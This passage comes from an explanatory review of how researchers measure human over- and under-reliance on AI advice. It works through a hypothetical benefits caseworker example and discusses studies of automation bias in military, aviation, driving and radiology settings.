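| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 4 |
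| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance | 10 |

The traditional approach uses only the system's advice and the person's final answer. By this measure, people over-rely when they end up with the system's wrong answer and under-rely when they reject its right answer.

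The appropriateness school follows Schemmer and colleagues, who label only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. If the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person abandons an answer that the AI shared, it is doubtful whether they relied on either. However, software that confirms a mistake may discourage someone from looking again, and a measure restricted to initial disagreements cannot detect this.

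The dominance school, which began with work by Cabitza and colleagues, labels every case by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental. It calls any switch to the AI's answer "over-reliance", even if the switch corrects a mistake.

The caseworker therefore over-relied on 14 payslips by the traditional school's definition and 22 by the dominance school's. Schemmer and colleagues, who also call incorrect AI reliance over-reliance, would count 4. The percentages also depend on the denominator. She accepted 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations (70 percent) and gave up a right answer in 4 of the 10 cases where she could have (40 percent). The appendix to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* divides those 4 cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 10 percent. A reader who sees only an over-reliance rate of 10 percent needs to find out what the researchers counted and what they divided it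 by.

The dominance school summarises its counts as odds ratios, for which Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, give the formulas. With *N* cases in all, its measure of automation bias is

[abandoned right answers / (N − abandoned right answers)] × [(N − kept right answers) / kept right answers],

where both counts cover only cases with wrong advice. For the caseworker this is (4/96) × (94/6), or about 0.65. A value above 1 would mean that she gave up right answers more often than she kept them. The matching measure of algorithm aversion compares the 12 times she refused right advice with the 18 times she accepted it as a correction. It comes to about 0.62, which is also on the good side of 1. Both results look favourable, yet the office would have had six more right answers if it had simply used the software's.

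### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two shares:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice.

The caseworker's relative AI reliance is 18/30 and her relative self-reliance is 6/10, so both are 60 percent. The ideal is 100 percent on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach it, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn.

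The two shares do not matter equally to the result. Her number of right answers is

50 + 30 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance,

so a point of relative AI reliance is worth three times as much as a point of relative self-reliance. Someone who always followed the software would score 100 percent on the first and zero on the second, and get 80 right. As long as the caseworker's relative AI reliance stays at 60 percent, even perfect self-reliance would bring her only to 78. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. By that standard she fails, and the two percentages do not reveal this without the number of cases behind each.

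Their own experiment shows why the two shares also need to be compared with each other. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
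| Switched to wrong advice (100% minus self-reliance) | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust rating out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The first group switched to right advice 30 percent of the time and to wrong advice 28 percent, a difference of 2 points. Schemmer and colleagues take the group's self-reliance of 72 percent as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice quite well, but people who could not tell good advice from bad, and mostly kept their own answers, would produce much the same figures. With highlights, the difference grew to about 8 points, which is better evidence that participants were telling good advice from bad. The caseworker's difference is 20 points, since she switched to right advice 60 percent of the time and to wrong advice 40 percent.

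They also read the relative AI reliance of 30 percent as severe under-reliance, which is doubtful too. Their AI was 86 percent accurate in general, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Participants on their own were right slightly more often than that, so it was sensible to mostly ignore the AI on those reviews. The two groups' trust ratings were nearly identical even though their relative AI reliance differed by 9 points, so a questionnaire would have missed the difference.

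A combined score can mislead in a similar way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counted reliance as appropriate if people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Adding explanations raised this share by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, so they were no better at catching errors. If an AI is right more often than not, people can raise the combined score by following it more, even if they can't tell when it is wrong. Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice reveals this.

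### How much advice, and which advice

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish how much AI advice people follow from how well they choose which advice to follow. Suppose an AI system is right about 7 cases in 10, and two people each follow 7 of its 10 recommendations. They rely on the system equally often, but the one who rejects the three wrong recommendations gets all ten cases right, while the one who rejects three correct recommendations gets only four right.

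Their approach has a practical advantage, because it does not need a first answer. An office that knows the software's accuracy (80 percent), the agreement rate (82 percent) and the accuracy of final decisions (74 percent) can work out the share of right advice that staff accepted:

(80 + 82 + 74 − 100) / 2 = 68 percent of all cases.

Staff therefore accepted wrong advice in 14 percent of cases, rejected right advice in 12 percent and rejected wrong advice in 6 percent. Without a record of their answers before they saw the advice, however, the office cannot tell how many of the errors they made by accepting wrong advice they would have made anyway.

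Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following an AI more often than it is right. The caseworker agrees with the software on 82 payslips and it is right about 80, so by this definition she over-relies slightly.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare a person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, knows how often the person and the AI are each right in each kind of case, and chooses between their answers. They object to judging each decision by whether the AI's advice turned out to be right, because the person has to decide before knowing that.

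For the caseworker, the useful information might be the quality of the photograph. Suppose that the 40 disagreements divide as follows.

| Photograph | Disagreements | Software right | Caseworker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Clear | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| All | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. In a yes-or-no task, this is the switch rate, which is 55 percent for the caseworker.

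The *rational baseline* is the result of the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. Always following the AI gives 80 right answers and never following it gives 60, so the baseline is 80.

The *rational benchmark* is the score a person would get by using the best rule based on what they can see. Here, that rule is to follow the software on blurred photographs and ignore it on clear ones, which gives 50 + 25 + 9 = 84 right answers. A person using this rule would follow the software in 26 of the 40 disagreements, or 65 percent. The caseworker followed it in 55 percent, so by this definition she under-relies on it.

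She loses 10 points against the benchmark, and Guo and colleagues split such a loss by asking how well a person could have done at the same reliance level. The caseworker followed the software 22 times. Ideally, all 22 would have been on blurred photographs, where it is right in 25 of 26 disagreements. She would have kept her own answer on the other four blurred photographs and on all the clear ones. On average this gives

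50 + 22 × 25/26 + 4 × 1/26 + 9 = 80.3 right answers.

So she loses about 3.7 points by following the software too rarely, which is *reliance loss*, and the other 6.3 by following it in the wrong cases, which is *discrimination loss*. The software was wrong in only one of the disagreements about blurred photographs, so at least 3 of the 4 times she gave up a right answer were on clear ones. It was right in only five of the disagreements about clear photographs, so at least 7 of the 12 times she refused right advice were on blurred ones.

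Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the amount the best combination of person and AI adds to the baseline, which here is four points. Her reliance loss is then 0.92 and her discrimination loss 1.58. Together, they equal 2.5 times what she could have gained by working with the software.

The same 100 decisions therefore count as heavy over-reliance by the traditional measure, slight over-reliance by Schoeffer and colleagues' definition and under-reliance by Guo and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues' result is the most useful for deciding what to do about the caseworker. Even the best rule accepts 11 of the 20 wrong recommendations, ten on payslips where she makes the same mistake as the software and one on a blurred photograph. A manager who saw only that she accepted 14 of the 20 might tell her to be more sceptical, but she would do worse if she responded by following the software less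 on blurred photographs.

The framework also measures how much a wrong reliance level worsens results. If the software and the caseworker were each right about half of the clear photographs on which they disagreed, she could expect the same result whether she followed it on all of them or none, so her reliance level could be anywhere between 65 and 100 percent. An office can also weight the errors, for example by counting rejecting a genuine payslip as several times worse than accepting a forged one, which may change the best rule.

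Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews. The AI alone did better than participants in every condition, and even the best combination of the two barely improved on the AI's score. No explanation could have helped participants score much higher than the AI, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

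The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers made the AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations brought no clear improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than the best rule would have, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so telling those participants to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem. The third experiment, on the effect of answering first, is discussed below.

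The benchmark depends on what information the analyst assumes a person can use. If the analyst treats each photograph as unique and looks up the right answer afterwards, the best possible result rises from 84 to 90, because the only unavoidable errors are the ten that the caseworker and the software share. The caseworker would then lose 16 points, half to the reliance level and half to discrimination. Guo and colleagues call this version an upper bound, because it credits the rational decision-maker with patterns that may be accidents of the data. They get a lower bound by grouping similar cases. The caseworker under-relies on the software by either benchmark, but the sizes of the two losses differ considerably. An office should say what it assumes staff can see, and test its groups on files it did not use to create them.

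Discrimination loss can also have two causes. The caseworker may misjudge when the software is right or when she is right herself. *Knowing About Knowing* checks for the second by asking people how many answers they got right and subtracting the actual number. If the caseworker thinks she got 75 payslips right on her own but got 60, she overestimates herself by 15. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which people who overestimated their own performance under-relied on an accurate AI.

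### The effect of answering first

Asking people to answer on their own first changes the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tend to produce a quick wrong answer. One group had no help. A second could consult ChatGPT from the start, using ready-made prompts that always led to accurate responses. A third was invited to answer alone first, then saw the same puzzle again with ChatGPT available.

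| Group | Right answers | Prompts used per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33.0% | None |
| AI from the start | 48.8% | 0.63 |
| Own answer first, then AI | 66.7% | 1.33 |

The third group answered only 38.5 percent of the puzzles correctly before consulting ChatGPT, so its members were not much better at them, but they used the help about twice as often. A test that asks people to answer first could therefore misrepresent how office staff use software that normally shows its verdict as soon as a file opens. The experiment cannot show whether answering first helps people reject bad advice, because it included no bad advice.

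The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, by Fogliato and colleagues, did include an imperfect AI. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and some answered before they saw the AI's prediction. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that answering first brought reliance closer to the best level but slightly increased discrimination loss. This suggests that answering first may affect how often people follow advice without helping them choose when to follow it.

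Schoeffer and colleagues also object that, with this design, people may anchor on their first answer and change it too little, and that in many real decisions people make no independent judgment before they see the AI's advice. They describe an alternative by Tejeda and colleagues, who inferred people's reliance from a statistical model of their decisions without asking for a first answer. Tejeda and colleagues checked the model's predictions in experiments on classifying everyday images, a task quite different from investigating fraud.

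An office could test how much giving a first answer affects the final one by asking for first answers on only a random sample of files. If agreement and accuracy are the same on those files as on the rest, the office can use the first answers with more confidence. The extra step may not take much time. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) report in *Who Goes First?* that 19 veterinary radiologists spent no longer on X-rays when they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings.

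### Who takes part, and for how long

Expert samples like that one are rare. In 20 of the 22 experiments covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, and about 45 percent of the studies gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. The experiments averaged about 309 participants. Large samples help to detect small differences between groups, but testing more crowd workers cannot show how an experienced investigator would behave.

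Stakes are usually low as well. Schemmer and colleagues paid their participants 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for each right answer, so someone who got all 16 reviews right earned less than two euros extra. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people were more willing to engage with an AI's explanations when good performance paid more. Crowd workers may therefore accept advice that a doctor would check. A caseworker with a family's income at stake but only three minutes per file might check the advice or just accept it, so an office has to measure reliance under its own workload.

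Most of these measures also assume a yes-or-no answer or a number. If a caseworker asks a chatbot to draft a letter, keeps half of it and rewrites the rest, neither the switch rate nor weight of advice describes what she did. Even in a yes-or-no task, the final answer does not show whether the person checked the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore recorded separately whether people followed the AI, used its explanation and used the underlying evidence. People who said they would rely more on the system tended to use its explanations more, but the correlation was only 0.26.

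A single session also misses changes in reliance over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. It proposes measuring four effects. Suppose caseworkers get the following shares of claims right a year into a trial.

| Caseworkers | Claims right |
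|---|---|
| Have never had the software | 60% |
| Are using it for the first time | 72% |
| Have used it all year and still have it | 66% |
| Have used it all year and have just lost it | 55% |

The *immediate effect* of the software is a gain of 12 points, from 60 to 72 percent. The *habituation effect* is a loss of 6 points, from 72 to 66, perhaps because people check less once they are used to the software. Together they make a *global effect* of 6 points, the office's gain from giving the software to everyone. The *skilling effect* is a loss of 5 points, from 60 for caseworkers who never had the software to 55 for those who have used it all year and then work without it.

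To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi would assign some people at random to have the software throughout and some never to have it. Others would start or stop using it at different dates. Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether to show the advice, so the unaided decisions come from people the software has already changed. If this part-time use affected the caseworkers as much as a full year with the software, such a trial would compare 66 percent with 55 percent and show a benefit of 11 points, nearly twice the real benefit.

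## When operators trust too much or too little

Automation bias leads to errors of *commission*, as when a caseworker follows a wrong flag, and errors of *omission*, as when she misses a fraudulent claim because the model did not flag it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces both to users who become less vigilant and leave a system more responsibility than its designers intended. The paper, a review of accidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also covers the opposite failure, in which people do not use correct information from their system.

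### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort, which can seem wasted when the software is usually right. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always reveals whether a flag is wrong. If 200 of the model's 1,000 flags are wrong, the caseworker finds one error for every 50 minutes of checking. If only 20 are wrong, finding each error takes her more than eight hours. She may be right to check less in the second case if an error only means that someone receives a polite letter, but not if it could take away a family's income. Because she does the checking while the claimant suffers most of the harm from errors, she will tend to underestimate how much checking is worthwhile.

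Handing mental work to a tool is called *cognitive offloading*. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes military AI as moving sensing, targeting and some elements of judgment into the system. Offloading becomes dangerous when an organisation still counts the operator as a check on the work she has handed over.

Attention can also lapse without any such calculation. In Lee's simulated plant, operators watched automation less when they trusted it. An operator who watches less notices fewer errors, so she has less reason to lower her trust and keeps watching less.

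This is why people may watch a system least when it rarely fails. If one flag in 200 is wrong, there is a 61 percent chance that a caseworker's first 100 flags contain no errors, so even perfect attention may not teach her that the model is fallible. Suppose an older model was wrong on 200 flags in 1,000, often enough to keep her alert, and she caught 90 percent of the errors and missed 20. The new model is wrong on only 20 flags in 1,000, but she has stopped looking for errors and catches two. A manager who assumed that she would still catch 90 percent would expect her to miss two, but she misses 18. The new model makes 90 percent fewer errors, yet almost as many claimants are wrongly flagged without her noticing.

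Those figures are invented, but there is some evidence for the effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that constantly high accuracy does, because the two kinds of aid differed in how steady their accuracy was as well as in how high it was.

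Long quiet periods also leave people unready to act. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, told Breaking Defense that it is unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99 percent of the time and then leap in. When ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the aircraft. A flurry of alerts made it very hard to understand what was happening. Automation had also made stalls so uncommon that pilots had little practice handling them.

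Frequent alarms can also wear down attention. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often halted with a poorly explained error message and prompted the operator to press a key to proceed. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Caseworkers who must click "confirm" on every flag may develop the same habit.

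Finally, when people and software share a task, no one may take responsibility for checking the result. The caseworker may assume that the supplier tested the model, while the supplier assumes that she will review each flag and the manager assumes that he has two safeguards. A whole institution can make this mistake. At the UK Post Office, 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted because people believed the figures from a faulty accounting system, which was not AI. As Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out, believing the figures meant accepting the unlikely idea that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

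### Patriot, Autopilot and the USS Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems with very similar automatic functions. Each can identify an aircraft or missile, assess whether it is a threat and, in its most automatic mode, fire without human input. The Army and the Navy have used them very differently.

The Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, partly because crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews a reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an engagement against a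 wrongly identified track. These crews had a formal chance to stop the launch, but they had learned to react quickly and not to question the system.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes the malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and the contractors who developed the software, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. The two explanations are compatible up to a point, since bad software can produce a false identification that a trusting crew then accepts. They differ on whether a more sceptical crew would have helped, which depends on whether the crew had other information that could have revealed the error. If they had none, confirming the track was reasonable despite the terrible result, and training them to doubt the system would mostly have slowed them down.

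Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls a car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. Shortly before the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot, in 2016, the company's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the system. He wrote, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits", because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added that this was not a recommended use. McNeill knew the rule and broke it anyway, so ignorance of the system's limits cannot fully explain drivers' lapses.

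In the fatal accident, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road-safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found that foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones. It also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks. Four months later the regulator opened an investigation into that update.

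The Navy gave people a larger role in Aegis. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, even when the system could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned them that some of the equipment might not be working properly. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

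Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected the system's output, which was correct, and treat the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The difference matters for prevention, because a crew that reads the display correctly but disbelieves it needs better reasons to trust the system, while one that misreads it under stress needs a clearer display. Ding includes the *Vincennes* among accidents in which decisions about software development were central.

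Fear of attack may have pushed both the Patriot crews and the crew of the *Vincennes* towards firing. The failures look like opposites because the Patriot crews followed a system that supported firing, while the *Vincennes* crew fired despite Aegis data that did not. If fear did influence both crews, the error an operator most fears may predict her behaviour better than her general trust in machines. Three disasters cannot establish this, and they don't show how often crews overrule a wrong identification or accept a correct one, because those cases rarely lead to an inquiry.

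### How far experience protects radiologists

Experiments can supply the missing cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

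| Readers | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the differences in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions overstate the harm, because they also include the help from right ones. If very experienced readers would have rated 65 percent correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 points and right ones raised it by about 17. The study also set the error rate artificially, at 12 in 40. Radiologists who worked with such a system for months might learn to doubt it, while a much better system might make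 them less careful.

Another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoids the first problem by comparing readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, some with AI marks on harmless features. Without AI, inexperienced readers judged those marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but with the false marks they did so in only 7. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

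Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected readers completely only in the smaller one. That experiment had only nine readers, so one or two unusually cautious experts could explain the result. The mammography experts may also have had a harder task, because they had to choose among several categories, and a suggestion can sway a close decision.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Knowledge of AI is a different kind of expertise from a radiologist's experience with scans. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether such knowledge affects reliance on AI in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to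 identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden.

After most answers, participants received advice and could change their answers. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn then compared how often people changed their answers after AI advice with their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

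| Background in AI | Switching at the lowest level | Highest rate of switching | Switching at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot strike a better balance. The curve peaked at a score of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also the average score, so "a little knowledge" is roughly what an ordinary adult has. The high-knowledge end of the curve is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

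Switching is also a poor measure of bias, because it counts corrected mistakes along with abandoned right answers. An appendix to the study has better evidence. Among people who did badly in practice, those with more background in AI chose better when to follow it. Of the switches that either corrected a mistake or introduced one, the share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent among those with the least background to nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

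### The West Point result

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier pictures, which participants could see well enough to check the AI's advice. Participants counted as following the advice if they changed their answer to match it.

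Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of trials. These are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the mistake was impossible, such as following wrong advice when the advice was right. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, each rate is about twice as high among trials where the mistake was possible.

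| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| "Rejected" right advice | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of trials with right advice | about 90% | about 89% |

The cadets still did better than the public after the correction. In their own separate statistical model, restricted to trials with wrong advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin estimate that the public took the advice 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent. Participants took wrong advice about twice as often as the headline figures suggest, but the cadets did so less than half as often as the public.

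The figure for right advice is much harder to interpret, because it may include people who already agreed with the advice. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the analysis included every easy picture with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected right advice. If nine people in ten really did refuse good advice, aversion would be the main problem in both groups.

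A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right. If they did equally well on the easy pictures, their first answer was already right in about 199 of the 258 trials with right advice, and only 59 needed correcting. They switched in 29, so they refused help about half the time they needed it, not 89 percent. The public got 52 percent right in practice, and the same calculation has them accepting wrong advice more often (35 percent) than right advice (20 percent). That result is odd, so their practice scores are probably a bad guide to their later answers. Until someone separates the trials by first answer, the 45 percent should not count as a measure of algorithm aversion in either group.

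Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as showing that training made the cadets better at evaluating AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin are more careful, however. They think training and exposure to AI make appropriate use more likely, although they say they cannot prove it.

The experiment did not assign anyone to training, and the two groups differed in many other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely familiar. The cadets attended one American institution, while the public came from nine countries. About 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the public. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small course credit, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. Most importantly, the cadets were much better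 at the task before they received any advice. The public was right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers.

The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, sex, age, attitudes to AI and background in AI. This makes it less likely that the cadets' skill alone explains the gap, although five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, we would expect people who knew more about AI to follow wrong advice less often, but background in AI did not significantly predict who followed it. The model could have missed a curved relationship like the one in the earlier survey. Even so, general military training, selection for the academy or effort could explain the gap just as well as AI education could.

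Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also found that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while young members of the public hardly distinguished between the descriptions. They take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the cadets were responding only to a claim, since the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but it would lead to over-reliance in an army whose suppliers exaggerate those results.

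Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today. To test the training fairly, researchers could randomly assign some cadets to learn about AI before the experiment and the others after it.

### When a strike may kill civilians

In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) studied decisions with more at stake than identifying aircraft in a survey. They built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether people would defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts.

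Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The summary in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes this as "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, which suggests that their reluctance came more from being unable to examine the recommendation than from disliking machines.

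Shereshevsky also says the experiment found no evidence of automation bias, and argues that legal scholars have assumed such bias without testing for it. He is right that they need evidence, but comparing two sources shows only which one people trust more, not whether they trust either too much. Suppose an officer approves 60 of 100 strikes recommended by analysts and 50 of 100 recommended by software, and only 40 in each group are justified. She trusts the software less than the analysts, but still approves at least ten unjustified strikes that it recommended. We would also need to know that the software was at least as good as the analysts before calling her reluctance excessive. Shereshevsky stresses that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

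Senior American officers express similar reservations. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a *conjoint* experiment, in which each participant rates a series of imaginary systems with randomly varied features, so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately. The officers read about a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI technology, and they rated their trust in it. Lushenko converted their ratings, which ranged from strong distrust to strong trust, to a scale from 0 to 1.

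The officers' average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the system and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, almost three times that of precision. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of casualties than at the lowest, which left it at 0.47, just below the midpoint. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it.

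On average, then, the officers' trust responded to how good the system was. At least one officer's view could not change in this way: "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." By Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, trust or distrust is unwarranted if the system's performance could not change it. But the officers were rating descriptions and were told to take every figure for precision or casualties as true. In a real operation, they would have to judge whether the supplier's figures were accurate. They also had no recommendation to accept or reject, so their ratings measure trust but give no direct evidence about reliance.

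### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Task | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify aircraft | Switching after advice | Most switching at about average knowledge of AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Identify aircraft | Switching to wrong or right advice | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
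| Shandler and colleagues | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or refuse a strike | Approval by source of information | More approval for human intelligence |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Rate imaginary systems | Stated trust | Lowest trust where civilian casualties were highest |

The studies conflict partly because they compare different quantities. Three of them involved some action and included both human and AI advisers, so they can be compared more directly. In the nine-country survey, people switched most for a well-tested human, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training. The cadets treated human and AI advisers about the same, and the Israeli personnel preferred humans. Overall, none of these groups followed AI much more readily than they followed people. That is evidence against a special deference to machines, but someone can still follow bad advice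 from both.

Stakes probably explain some of the rest. The best evidence is that the Israeli study found the strongest preference for humans in strikes with high collateral damage. The tasks also differed in what a doubtful participant could do. Someone who doubts a strike recommendation can refuse it, and people generally judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. Someone identifying an aircraft has no such option and must choose "friendly" or "enemy". For a Patriot crew, holding fire could be fatal. High stakes might therefore make people more reluctant to follow AI advice to attack, but less reluctant to follow AI advice to defend themselves.

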